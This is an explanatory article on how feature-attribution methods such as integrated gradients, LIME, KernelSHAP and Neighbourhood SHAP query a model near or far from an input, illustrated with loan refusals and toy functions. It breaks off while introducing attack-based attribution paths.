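# Local and global exploration of a model's inputs when explaining a single prediction

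## How a prediction is explained by querying the model at other inputs

Explaining a prediction means accounting for the output a trained machine-learning model gives on one input, such as a loan application or a photograph. Many models are too complex for anyone to follow their computation, so most explanation methods treat the model as a black box and study only its inputs and outputs. These methods usually produce an attribution, which gives each input feature a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. To get the scores, a method runs the model on other inputs and summarises how the output changes. Researchers disagree about how far these other inputs should be from the original, and the choice affects what the explanation means.

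### A refused loan

Suppose a bank refuses a loan because its model estimates that the applicant's risk of default is above the bank's cutoff. In the United States, the bank must be able to give the "principal reasons" for the refusal. According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026), the law requires those reasons to reflect the real basis of the model's decision. But the model outputs only one number, which could come from a model that uses only missed payments, only the share of the credit line in use, or any mixture of the two. To distinguish these possibilities, someone has to choose new values for the applicant's record and run the model again.

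Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) found in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that the explanation depends considerably on that decision. They simulated credit records, trained a model on them, and explained each refusal by comparing the refused applicant with 50 others who had narrowly passed. One refused applicant had an account at least 90 days past due and was using 53 percent of a credit limit of about $30,800. In a comparison with 50 narrow passers drawn at random, missed payments contributed +1.87 to a total gap of 1.76 in log odds (the logarithm of the odds of default), and revolving credit contributed −0.07. A contribution can exceed the total gap because other features have negative contributions.

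Sudjianto and Burakov then chose a different 50 people who had narrowly passed, the ones who most often landed in the same branches of the model's decision trees as the applicant. All of them had missed payments too, but on average they used only 27 percent of their limits. Although the applicant and the model were the same, revolving credit was now the leading reason, at +1.14, and missed payments fell to +0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large, but the leading reason changed for 32 percent of all refusals. US rules don't settle which comparison is right, because they describe comparisons both with applicants near the passing score and with applicants in general.

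Many methods explain a prediction by querying the model at other inputs. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes 26 of them as ways of simulating the removal of a feature. They differ in how they remove the feature, which behaviour of the model they examine, and how they summarise the feature's influence. How a method removes features largely determines which inputs it queries.

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input whose prediction is being explained, $x_1, \dots, x_d$ are its features, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

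### The gradient and integrated gradients

The cheapest method never leaves the original input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated an image classifier around a given image by a straight-line formula, the first-order Taylor expansion:

$$f(z) \approx f(x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\,(z_i - x_i).$$

They took the size of each derivative as the importance of that pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel changes the output a lot. One backward pass through the network computes all the derivatives. This requires access to the network's internals, so the method is not strictly black-box, but one can estimate the same derivatives by changing each feature slightly and rerunning the model. The gradient describes only how the model responds to vanishingly small changes.

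That can be badly misleading. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, evaluated at $x = 1$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ the output rises from 0 to 0.993, and the model's only feature is responsible for all of the increase. Yet the curve is nearly flat at $x = 1$, where the gradient is about 0.034. This is called saturation. Similarly, if a borrower has a dozen missed payments, one more or less might hardly change the model's estimate, even though the missed payments are why it is so high.

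Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, repairs this by looking further away. The user first picks a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of features. For images this is often a black picture. The method then walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input, measures the gradient along the way, and adds up the results:

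$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\alpha$ marks the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope with respect to feature $i$ along the line, and the factor in front is the change in feature $i$ from the baseline to the input. In the saturated example with a baseline of 0, the average slope is 0.993 and the feature changes by 1, so its attribution is 0.993. The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 points on the line are usually enough to approximate the integral.

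The queries therefore run from the original input to the baseline, however far away that is. With a black baseline, they are copies of the photograph ranging from black to full brightness. The choice of baseline matters, as the choice of comparison applicants did. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, Sarpong and Commey attribute one half to each feature when the baseline is $(0, 0)$. When the baseline is $(1, 0)$, the second feature receives all of the attribution because only that feature changes.

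### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which needs no derivatives. LIME imitates the black box around $x$ with a surrogate, a model simple enough to read.

1. Describe the input by components a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. A list $m$ of ones and zeros, called a mask, records which components are present. The original input is all ones.
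2. Draw masks at random, choosing first how many components to keep and then which ones.
3. Turn each mask into an actual input $z$, for example by greying out the absent patches, and run the model to get $f(z)$.
4. Give each query a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original, $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where the width $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear surrogate $g(m) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i m_i$ by minimising

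$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(m)\big)^2,$$

while allowing only a small number of non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the attributions.

Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for local fidelity, their term for agreement between the surrogate and the black box on inputs near the explained one. But their method samples inputs both close to $x$ and far from it, and gives the distant ones less weight. Step 2 picks the number of surviving components uniformly at random, so an image with almost every patch greyed out is about as likely a query as one with a single patch missing.

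For records such as loan applications, LIME uses the training data to generate new values, since there are no patches to grey out. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) models these queries as draws from a normal distribution whose mean and spread come from the training data. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020) notes that the width $\sigma$ in the default software grows with the number of features. This makes LIME less local than its name suggests.

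### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the earnings of a team among its members. Applied to a model, the members are the features. Put the features in a random order, reveal them one at a time, and note how much the output moves when feature $i$ appears. The average of that movement over all orders is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

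where $N$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argued for these values with a uniqueness theorem. Among attributions that add up in the manner of LIME's surrogate, only the Shapley values match the model's output at $x$ exactly, give nothing to missing features, and never fall when a model changes so that the feature contributes more. The theorem takes $v$ as given, though, and most of the difficulty is in $v$.

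Most models can't run on a record with missing values, so the usual remedy is to fill each absent feature with values from reference data and average the outputs. Each query therefore combines some of the applicant's values with some of another person's. Researchers disagree about whether the filled-in values should depend on the features already known. Sudjianto and Burakov computed their loan attributions this way, dividing the credit record into six blocks and running the model 64 times for each comparison applicant. They had to replace credit limit, balance and utilisation together because utilisation is the balance divided by the limit, and replacing only one of the three would make the record impossible. They did not check whether the combinations across blocks were plausible.

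The number of hybrids doubles with every feature. At 20 features there are over a million. KernelSHAP, also from Lundberg and Lee, replaces the enumeration by the same kind of weighted regression that LIME uses, without the limit on coefficients and with a particular weight for each mask:

$$\pi(m) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d - k)},$$

where $k$ is the number of features that keep their original values. If the regression includes every mask, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values; in practice the software samples some of the masks. At $k = 0$ and $k = d$ the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to agree with the model on the fully replaced record and on the original.

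KernelSHAP's weight is symmetric in $k$, unlike LIME's. With six blocks, a hybrid that keeps five of the applicant's blocks has weight 1/6, and so does a hybrid that keeps only one. A hybrid that keeps three has weight 1/36. The formula does not discount a query for being far from $x$. A query's distance from $x$ depends on how many features the method replaces and on how much the reference records differ from $x$.

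Shapley values and integrated gradients can disagree even with the same input and baseline, because they query the model at different points in between. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$ with a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the baseline to the input, where $x_1$ is always the smaller number, so it attributes the entire output of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley calculation instead uses $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$, where the output is 0, and splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

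### Which inputs are realistic, and which ones the explanation is about

A model learns from examples drawn from a data distribution, which describes how often each kind of input occurs. An input is in-distribution if it is reasonably probable under that distribution. The training data put little or no constraint on the model's output for other inputs, where it has to extrapolate.

When inputs have many features, nearly all possible inputs are unrealistic. Setting the pixels of an image at random produces noise and practically never a face. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes the common assumption that real data lie near a much lower-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the space of all possible inputs. Inputs away from this surface are called off-manifold. The same text cautions that machine-learning researchers use "manifold" loosely,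 without its strict mathematical meaning.

Suppose the two features in the product model $x_1 x_2$ are always equal in real data, so that the manifold is the diagonal line. Integrated gradients from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ stays on the diagonal, but the Shapley calculation has to query $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which never occur. A straight path does not always avoid unrealistic inputs, however, because if the baseline is unrealistic, as a black image may be, the first part of the path is too. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, distinguishes queries that are only unusual, such as a rare combination of features, from those that break a known constraint, such as a negative value for something that cannot be negative.

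Burger also distinguishes two distributions that are easy to run together. The fitting distribution $Q_x$ is the one from which an explainer draws the inputs it queries. The evaluation distribution $\mu_x$ is the one on which somebody later checks the explanation against the model. For a surrogate $g$, Burger measures the disagreement as

$$D_{\mu_x}(g, f) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mu_x}\big[(g(z) - f(z))^2\big],$$

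the average squared difference over inputs drawn from $\mu_x$. The two distributions need not match. LIME may fit its surrogate on half-grey pictures while the user cares about ordinary photographs, and a good score on the first is no assurance about the second.

Researchers often check image attributions differently, using the deletion and insertion scores that Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) introduced in *RISE*. The deletion score is the area under the curve of the predicted class's probability as one removes pixels from the image, starting with those with the highest attribution. A low score is good. The insertion score is the same area measured as one adds pixels in the same order to a blank or blurred canvas, so a high score is good. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts at the original image and stays close to it at first, while insertion starts at a baseline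 far from it.

One requirement for all of these procedures is that they query only inputs of the kind the model learned from. Petsiuk and colleagues mention that an oval patch of a photograph on a plain canvas may lead a classifier to report a balloon, and an attribution built on such outputs would partly reflect the canvas. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly worry that some Shapley hybrids may be very different from anything in the training data.

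The other requirement is that the queries cover enough of the region of interest, meaning the inputs the explanation is supposed to be about. Sundararajan and colleagues raise the opposite objection to LIME, that the local region it explores is not guaranteed to extend beyond the flat part of a saturated model. If it doesn't, an important feature can look irrelevant. The two requirements conflict when the region of interest is wide. A refused applicant may want to know how the model would have treated a record with no missed payments. That record is some distance from the applicant's own, and if the explainer changes only the missed payments, the result may be a record that no real borrower has.

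## What makes an explanation local

Researchers call the gradient, LIME and Shapley values "local" methods because each explains a single prediction instead of the whole model. Despite the name, these methods often query the model on inputs far from the one being explained. *On Locality of Local Explanation Models* (Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues, 2021) argues that Shapley values and the version of LIME for tabular data mostly capture how the model behaves across the whole population.

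### Centre, size and weighting

Keeping the queries near an input requires choosing the neighbourhood's centre, its size, and a way to limit the influence of distant inputs.

The obvious place to centre the queries is the input. If the classifier gives the same answer all around the input, however, queries there can't show what would change that answer. Some methods therefore centre the queries on the nearest point where the prediction flips. A method can also centre them on the average of the training data, which does not depend on the input.

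The size of the neighborhood is usually a single number, a radius or a bandwidth, whose meaning depends on the features' units and number. Integrated gradients has no such setting because the baseline determines how far its queries go.

To limit the influence of distant inputs, an explainer can sample only nearby or, like LIME, sample widely and give distant samples less weight. With unlimited queries the two come to the same thing. If $Q$ is the wide distribution and $\pi_x$ the weight, then

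$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\big[\pi_x(z)\,(f(z)-g(z))^2\big] = c\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q'}\big[(f(z)-g(z))^2\big],$$

where $Q'$ is the narrower distribution whose density is proportional to $\pi_x(z)\,Q(z)$, and $c$ does not depend on the surrogate $g$. The same surrogate minimises both sides.

With a limited number of queries, weighting can waste nearly all of them. Statisticians measure the waste by the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative. For example, a table might have ten independent features, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The effective sample size is largest when the input being explained is at the average of all ten. Even there, with weights $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ and a width of $\sigma = 0.5$, LIME's documented default of 5,000 samples for tables is only as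 informative as about two equally weighted samples. A user who narrows the kernel to make the explanation more local may end up with a surrogate that depends on only a few points.

### Coverage and local mass

The neighbourhood is where the explainer runs the model. It need not be the region in which the explanation is supposed to hold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, make that region part of the explanation. For them, a local explanation of a classifier at $x$ is a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region containing $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier that should agree with the model inside it. The local mass is the probability that a new input from the data distribution $P$ falls in the region:

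$$\Lambda(x) = \Pr_{z \sim P}\,[\,z \in R_x\,].$$

An explanation isn't useful when its region is as small or as large as possible. If the region contains only $x$, a constant classifier fits perfectly but gives no information beyond the prediction. If the region is the whole input space and the simple classifier still fits, there is no reason to keep the complicated model. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg don't know what the ideal local mass is, so they treat local mass as a property of an explanation and not as a measure of its quality.

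Coverage, as distinct from local mass, is how much of the region of interest the queries reach, and it depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose a bank explains a refusal with a rule that it claims holds for every borrower with ten or more missed payments. If 1 percent of borrowers fit that description, the local mass is 0.01. If the bank ran the model on many varied records from that group, its queries cover the group well. But if the applicant wants to know how the model treats people with no missed payments, the same queries cover none of the region of interest. Conversely, a bank could claim that a rule holds for all borrowers, which gives a local mass of 1, after querying only records that closely resemble the applicant's.

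Different readers of the same explanation may need it to cover different regions of the input space. In *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) give the example of a refused customer, who may want to know what sets them apart from similar customers whose applications were accepted, and a regulator, who may be looking for discrimination. They criticize surrogate methods for rarely making clear which of these needs they serve.

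Anchors looks for a box around the input in which the prediction hardly ever changes. Its term "coverage" can mislead, because it means the share of the data inside the box rather than how much of each feature the box spans. The difference matters most when there are many features. A box that spans the middle half of each of 20 independent features contains only $0.5^{20}$ of the data, about one input in a million. Such small regions make an explanation hard to check against real cases.

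Most methods do not specify the region where an explanation applies. LIME, for example, returns coefficients without the range of inputs for which they hold. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg interpret gradient-based explanations as linear classifiers on a small ball around the input, with a radius that varies by method. They exclude Shapley values from their definition because it is unclear what the region, or even the local classifier, would be.

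### Eight methods as one fitting problem

It is easier to compare methods by their queries, which are always known. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight popular methods can all be understood as fitting a simple model to the black box. A random perturbation $\xi$ from a distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ turns the input $x$ into a query $x_\xi$, either by adding to it or by multiplying it. The explanation is then

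$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}}\; \ell(f, g, x, \xi),$$

where $\mathcal{G}$ is a class of simple models, here linear ones, and $\ell$ is a loss that measures how badly $g$ fits $f$ at the query. Han and colleagues call this local function approximation. They require a loss whose average is zero exactly when the two models agree at every query.

Four of the eight methods are new to this report. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and C-LIME fits a linear model to the outputs on such copies. Gradient × Input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how much the output changes.

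| Method | Queries around $x$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | $x$ plus normal noise of spread $\sigma$ | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | $x$ plus normal noise of spread $\sigma$ | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | The same, as $\sigma$ shrinks to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ uniform from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | $\alpha x$, with $\alpha$ uniform from $a$ to 1, as $a$ approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
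| LIME | $x$ with some features set to zero, in proportion to LIME's weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | $x$ with some features set to zero, in proportion to the Shapley weights | Squared error |
| Occlusion | $x$ with one random feature set to zero | Squared error, on the change in output |

Squared error compares the outputs of the model and the surrogate, while gradient matching compares their gradients. If the surrogate is linear with gradient $w$, gradient matching minimises the average of $\lVert \nabla f(x_\xi) - w \rVert^2$ over noisy copies $x_\xi$ of the input $x$. The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean, so $w$ is the average gradient over the noisy copies, which is SmoothGrad. As the noise shrinks, $w$ becomes the gradient at $x$. For queries of the form $\alpha x$, the chain rule adds a factor of $x$, which gives integrated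 gradients with a baseline of zero.

The methods also differ in the units of their explanations, which the table leaves out and Han and colleagues discuss separately. Take the linear model $f(x) = 3x$ at $x = 2$. The gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME give 3, the effect of increasing $x$ by one. The other five methods give 6, the feature's total contribution relative to zero. A linear model behaves the same way everywhere, so the neighbourhood can't be the reason for this disagreement, which would remain even if all the methods made the same queries.

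The framework also shows that queries can extend far from the input yet cover the range in between poorly. LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion, as the table describes them, use only two values of each feature, the original and zero. In an example adapted from Han and colleagues, $f(x) = \sin(\pi x)$ and the input is $x = 1$. The output is 0 at both $x = 1$ and $x = 0$, so all three methods give the feature a score of zero, although the output rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$.

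### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use the framework to prove that no explanation fits well in every neighbourhood, unless the black box is itself a simple model. Let

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{z} \, \ell(f, g, z)$$

be the worst error, over all possible inputs, of the best simple model. Now take any explanation $g^*$ whose error is at most $\epsilon$ throughout a neighbourhood $\mathcal{Z}_1$ of $x$. According to the theorem, $x$ has another neighbourhood, $\mathcal{Z}_2$, in which the error of $g^*$ reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

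The proof is short:

1. Search the whole input space for the input $z_{\text{adv}}$ where $g^*$ fits worst.
2. Let $\mathcal{Z}_2$ be the uniform distribution on the straight line from $x$ to $z_{\text{adv}}$.
3. The largest error on this line is the largest error of $g^*$ anywhere. It can't be below $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, because no simple model has a smaller worst error than that.

For example, let $f(z) = z^2$ for $z$ between 0 and 1, and explain the prediction at 0 with a straight line. The tangent there is $g^*(z) = 0$, which is very accurate for small $z$. The best straight line for the whole interval, $z - 1/8$, is off by at most 1/8, so by the theorem the tangent's squared error must reach at least 1/64 in some neighbourhood, and it actually reaches 1 at $z = 1$.

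This result is weaker than its name suggests. The second neighbourhood may stretch to the far end of the input space and contain only inputs that never occur. The theorem concerns the largest error in that neighbourhood, so the average error could still be tiny. It also doesn't imply that two sensible neighbourhoods of moderate size would produce noticeably different explanations, and it isn't a problem for a user who cares only about inputs close to $x$. But it does mean that a user can't ask for the best explanation without specifying where it should be accurate.

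Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an experiment. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from 20 features of a country and explained 100 of its predictions with seven of the methods. Then they altered the features that each method had ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is right. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, Occlusion, integrated gradients and Gradient × Input did best. When they added normally distributed noise instead, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best. They conclude that the kind of perturbation used in the test determines which method performs best.

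That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of neighbourhoods. Setting a feature to zero tests its total contribution, which the first group of methods measures, while adding noise tests its slope, which the second group measures. A purely linear model would produce the same split, even though the theorem places no constraint on linear models, for which $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is zero.

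### Where LIME takes its samples from

LIME is the method most closely associated with the word "local", but published descriptions disagree about where it samples, even in two papers that share three authors. Poyiadzi and colleagues describe LIME as sampling tabular data from a normal distribution centred on the input being explained. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, describe a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the data, regardless of the input.

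The documentation supports the second description. LIME has an option called "sample_around_instance", which is off by default, and without it the normal distribution is centred on the mean of the data. But neither description applies under LIME's default settings, because LIME also sorts the values of each numerical feature into four bins, the quartiles of the training data. In *lime tabular*, a copy of the source code for tables, LIME uses a normal distribution around the input or the mean only if the user turns this binning off. Otherwise "sample_around_instance" has no effect.

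With the default settings, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for each feature, independently of the input and of the other features. It draws a value from that bin and runs the model on the resulting record. For the surrogate, it replaces each value with 1 if the value lies in the same bin as the input's value, and with 0 otherwise. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* analyses this default mathematically. The queries are not centred on the input and range over the whole data set, so any locality has to come from the weights.

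The weights provide very little of it. They depend only on how many features fall in a different bin from the input's. If $k$ of the $d$ features do, the formula in the code, with the default kernel width of $0.75\sqrt{d}$, works out to

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{k}{1.125\,d}\right).$$

A typical random record differs from the input in three quarters of its features and gets a weight of 0.51, compared with 1 for the input. Even a record that differs in every feature gets 0.41.

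Counting matching bins can also reverse the order of distances. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues give an example in a supplement to their paper. For the input $(1, 1, 1)$, a query at $(1, 1, 10000)$ matches in two features, so it gets more weight than a query at $(1, 2, 2)$, which matches in one but is far closer.

Yet the explanation still depends on the input. Two inputs get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, if they share a bin in every feature. With ten independent features, about one pair in a million does. LIME does not explore the input's surroundings closely, though users may take this sensitivity to the input as a sign that it does.

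### Centring on the decision boundary

Laugel and colleagues tested how wide sampling affects the explanation. They used the half-moons data, a standard toy problem with two features where the two classes form interlocking crescents. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 1,000 points. Its decision boundary, the line where its predicted class changes, bends around the crescents. They then used LIME to explain three predictions in different parts of the plane and drew the straight boundary that each surrogate implied.

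LIME's three lines had similar slopes, although the forest's boundary runs in clearly different directions near the three points. Near one point, the boundary slopes down while LIME's line slopes up. The surrogates had picked up the overall division between the crescents. Laugel and colleagues conclude that features with a global influence can hide those that matter only locally. They presumably ran LIME without its default binning, because a sloping line requires a surrogate that uses the actual feature values.

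To put a number on the problem, they defined local fidelity as

$$\text{LocalFid}(x, g) = \text{Acc}_{z \in V_x}\big(f(z), g(z)\big),$$

where $V_x$ is a ball around $x$ and the test inputs $z$ are uniformly distributed in it. The accuracy measure is the AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random input from one of the model's classes above a random input from the other. Guessing scores 0.5. They express the ball's radius as a fraction of the distance from $x$ to the farthest record in the data. For all three half-moons predictions, LIME's fidelity was markedly worse in small balls than in large ones, which is the wrong way round for a local method.

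Their alternative, LocalSurrogate, moves the centre to the decision boundary, so that the queries include both classes:

1. Search in growing spheres around $x$ until one contains an input that the model puts in the other class. Call the nearest such input $x_{\text{border}}$.
2. Draw queries uniformly from a ball around $x_{\text{border}}$.
3. Run the model on them and fit a linear surrogate, without weights.

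Laugel and colleagues compared the method with default LIME and with a LIME whose kernel they had narrowed and tuned for each data set. The average local fidelities were:

| Data | LIME | LIME, tuned kernel | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
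| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The test balls had a radius of 0.05, though the text gives 0.2 for the half-moons. On the half-moons, narrowing the kernel works almost as well as the new method. On the four real data sets narrowing it barely helps, and on the tennis data it makes the results slightly worse. The number of features probably explains the difference. With two features, enough of LIME's widely scattered samples land near the input for weighting them by distance to be effective, but with many features hardly any do.

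The comparison shows that sampling nearby can work much better than down-weighting distant samples. But LocalSurrogate changes both the centre and the sampling, and Laugel and colleagues did not test a version that samples uniformly around $x$, so the comparison doesn't show that the boundary is the right centre. The test is also closer to LocalSurrogate than to LIME, because the test inputs and LocalSurrogate's queries are both drawn uniformly from a ball, regardless of which records actually occur.

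Moving the centre also changes what the explanation describes. If $x$ lies deep inside its class, the ball around $x_{\text{border}}$ may not contain $x$, and the surrogate then describes the place where the decision would flip. That may be more useful to a refused applicant. Poyiadzi and colleagues add that it is unclear how large the ball should be, and that one boundary point may not be enough when the boundary passes the input on several sides.

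### Shapley values from a neighbourhood

Shapley values have no decision boundary or kernel width to adjust, but they do have reference data, and the reference data can be more or less local. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model of two features:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} 2x_2^2 & \text{if } x_1 > 0,\\ -x_2^2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The features are independent and standard normal, and the input has $x_2 = 2$. If $x_1$ is positive, the output is 8. One might expect feature 1 to matter a lot when $x_1$ is just above zero, where a small decrease would change the output to −4, and much less when $x_1$ is far from zero.

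The Shapley value averages two steps, one for each order in which the features can appear. Let $p$ be the share of the reference data with positive $x_1$, and $q$ the average of $x_2^2$ in it. If feature 1 comes first, the expected output moves from $(3p-1)q$ to $2q$, a change of $3(1-p)q$. If it comes second, the output moves from $4(3p-1)$ to 8, a change of $12(1-p)$. The average is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{3}{2}\,(1-p)(4+q).$$

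In the whole population $p = 1/2$ and $q = 1$, so $\phi_1 = 3.75$. The value of $x_1$ does not appear in the formula, so the score is 3.75 whether $x_1$ is 0.01 or 10. For every negative $x_1$ it is −3.75. In Ghalebikesabi and colleagues' experiment, LIME's score was also constant on each side of the boundary.

Their remedy, Neighbourhood SHAP, fills in absent features from reference records that resemble the input. (SHAP is the common name for Shapley values as Lundberg and Lee apply them to models.) Let $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(L)}$ be the reference records, $S$ the features already known and $\bar S$ the absent ones. The expected output becomes a weighted average,

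$$v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f\big(x_S, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D\big(x_{\bar S}, x^{(i)}_{\bar S}\big)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same. Ordinary Shapley values are the case in which all weights are equal. The model runs on the same hybrids whatever the bandwidth $\sigma$ is, so trying another bandwidth requires no new queries.

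In the example, the formula for $\phi_1$ still holds, but $p$ and $q$ now describe the neighbourhood. The weights turn the standard normal distribution of feature 1 into a normal distribution with mean $2x_1/(\sigma^2+2)$ and variance $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+2)$, and likewise for feature 2. As $x_1$ grows, less of the neighbourhood lies across the boundary, so $1-p$ shrinks and the score fades:

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | $\phi_1$ at $x_1 = 0.5$ | $\phi_1$ at $x_1 = 1$ | $\phi_1$ at $x_1 = 2$ |
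|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary Shapley values) | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.42 | 3.12 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 2.58 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Each score depends on which inputs the prediction is compared with, so no row gives the true importance of feature 1. At $x_1 = 2$, a score of 3.75 reasonably explains why the output is 8 when the population average is 0.5, since half the population has a negative $x_1$. A score of 0.10 reasonably explains why the output differs from that of similar inputs. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues present their method as a complement to ordinary Shapley values and suggest plotting the scores over a range of bandwidths.

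With a very large bandwidth, the method gives ordinary Shapley values. With a very small one, all scores approach zero, because they add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the average output in the neighbourhood, which vanishes. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $x_1 = 0.5$, the output is 8, but feature 1 gets almost nothing and feature 2 gets 0.07. The gradient does not vanish in this limit, because it measures a slope, and the slope for feature 2 is still 8. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues recommend rescaling the scores before comparing them across bandwidths. Small bandwidths also make the scores noisy, especially where data are sparse, because few reference records carry any weight, and rescaling does not fix this.

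A linear surrogate on the same neighbourhood, the more obvious way to be local, can get the sign of a feature's effect wrong near a boundary. At $x_1 = -0.2$ the output is $-x_2^2$, which falls as $x_2$ rises. But with $\sigma = 1$, 41 percent of the neighbourhood has a positive $x_1$, where the output rises with $x_2$ twice as steeply as it falls on the other side, so the best linear fit gives feature 2 a slope of about +0.6. Neighbourhood SHAP gives feature 2 an attribution of −0.7, because it keeps $x_1$ at its actual value in half of the comparison.

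The choice of bandwidth can also change the sign of a score on real data. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues explained a model's forecast of bike rentals for a very hot day. Temperature had a positive Shapley value, in line with its overall correlation of +0.47 with rentals, but its score in a small neighbourhood was negative. The correlation among days of similar temperature was also negative, but at −0.08 it only weakly supports the negative score.

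Drawing on nearby records also makes the hybrids more realistic. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues show this with data that lie on a ring. Suppose the ring has radius 1 and the input is $(1, 0)$. A reference record at $(0, 1)$ produces the hybrids $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$, one well outside the ring and the other at its empty centre. A closer reference record at about $(0.995, 0.1)$ produces $(1, 0.1)$ and $(0.995, 0)$, both within about 0.005 of the ring. On real tables, they trained classifiers to tell genuine records from hybrids, and the classifiers did significantly worse when the reference records came from a small neighbourhood. The benefit depends on a small enough bandwidth and on the input having close neighbours in the data.

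## The argument for exploring only near the input, and the Local Attribution method

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues let the user choose the width of the neighbourhood, but Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* that it should always be narrow. They say an explainer should query the model only within a few percent of the input's values, because the model's behaviour further away has no bearing on the prediction. They based Local Attribution (LA), a method for image classifiers, on this argument. They direct it against integrated gradients, which queries the model all the way to a baseline, and against a family of methods that use adversarial attacks to generate their queries.

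### Paths that follow an attack

An adversarial attack looks for a small change to an input that makes a model change its answer. The usual recipe uses the loss $L(x; y)$, which measures how badly the model's output fits class $y$ and is typically minus the logarithm of that class's probability. The attacker starts at $x^0 = x$ and raises the loss step by step:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla L(x^k; y))\big).$$

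Every feature moves by the same amount $\alpha$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. The operation $\Pi$ pulls the result back if it strays beyond a set distance from $x$. An explainer can add up gradients along the way:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k (x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k)\,\frac{\partial L(x^k; y)}{\partial x_i}.$$

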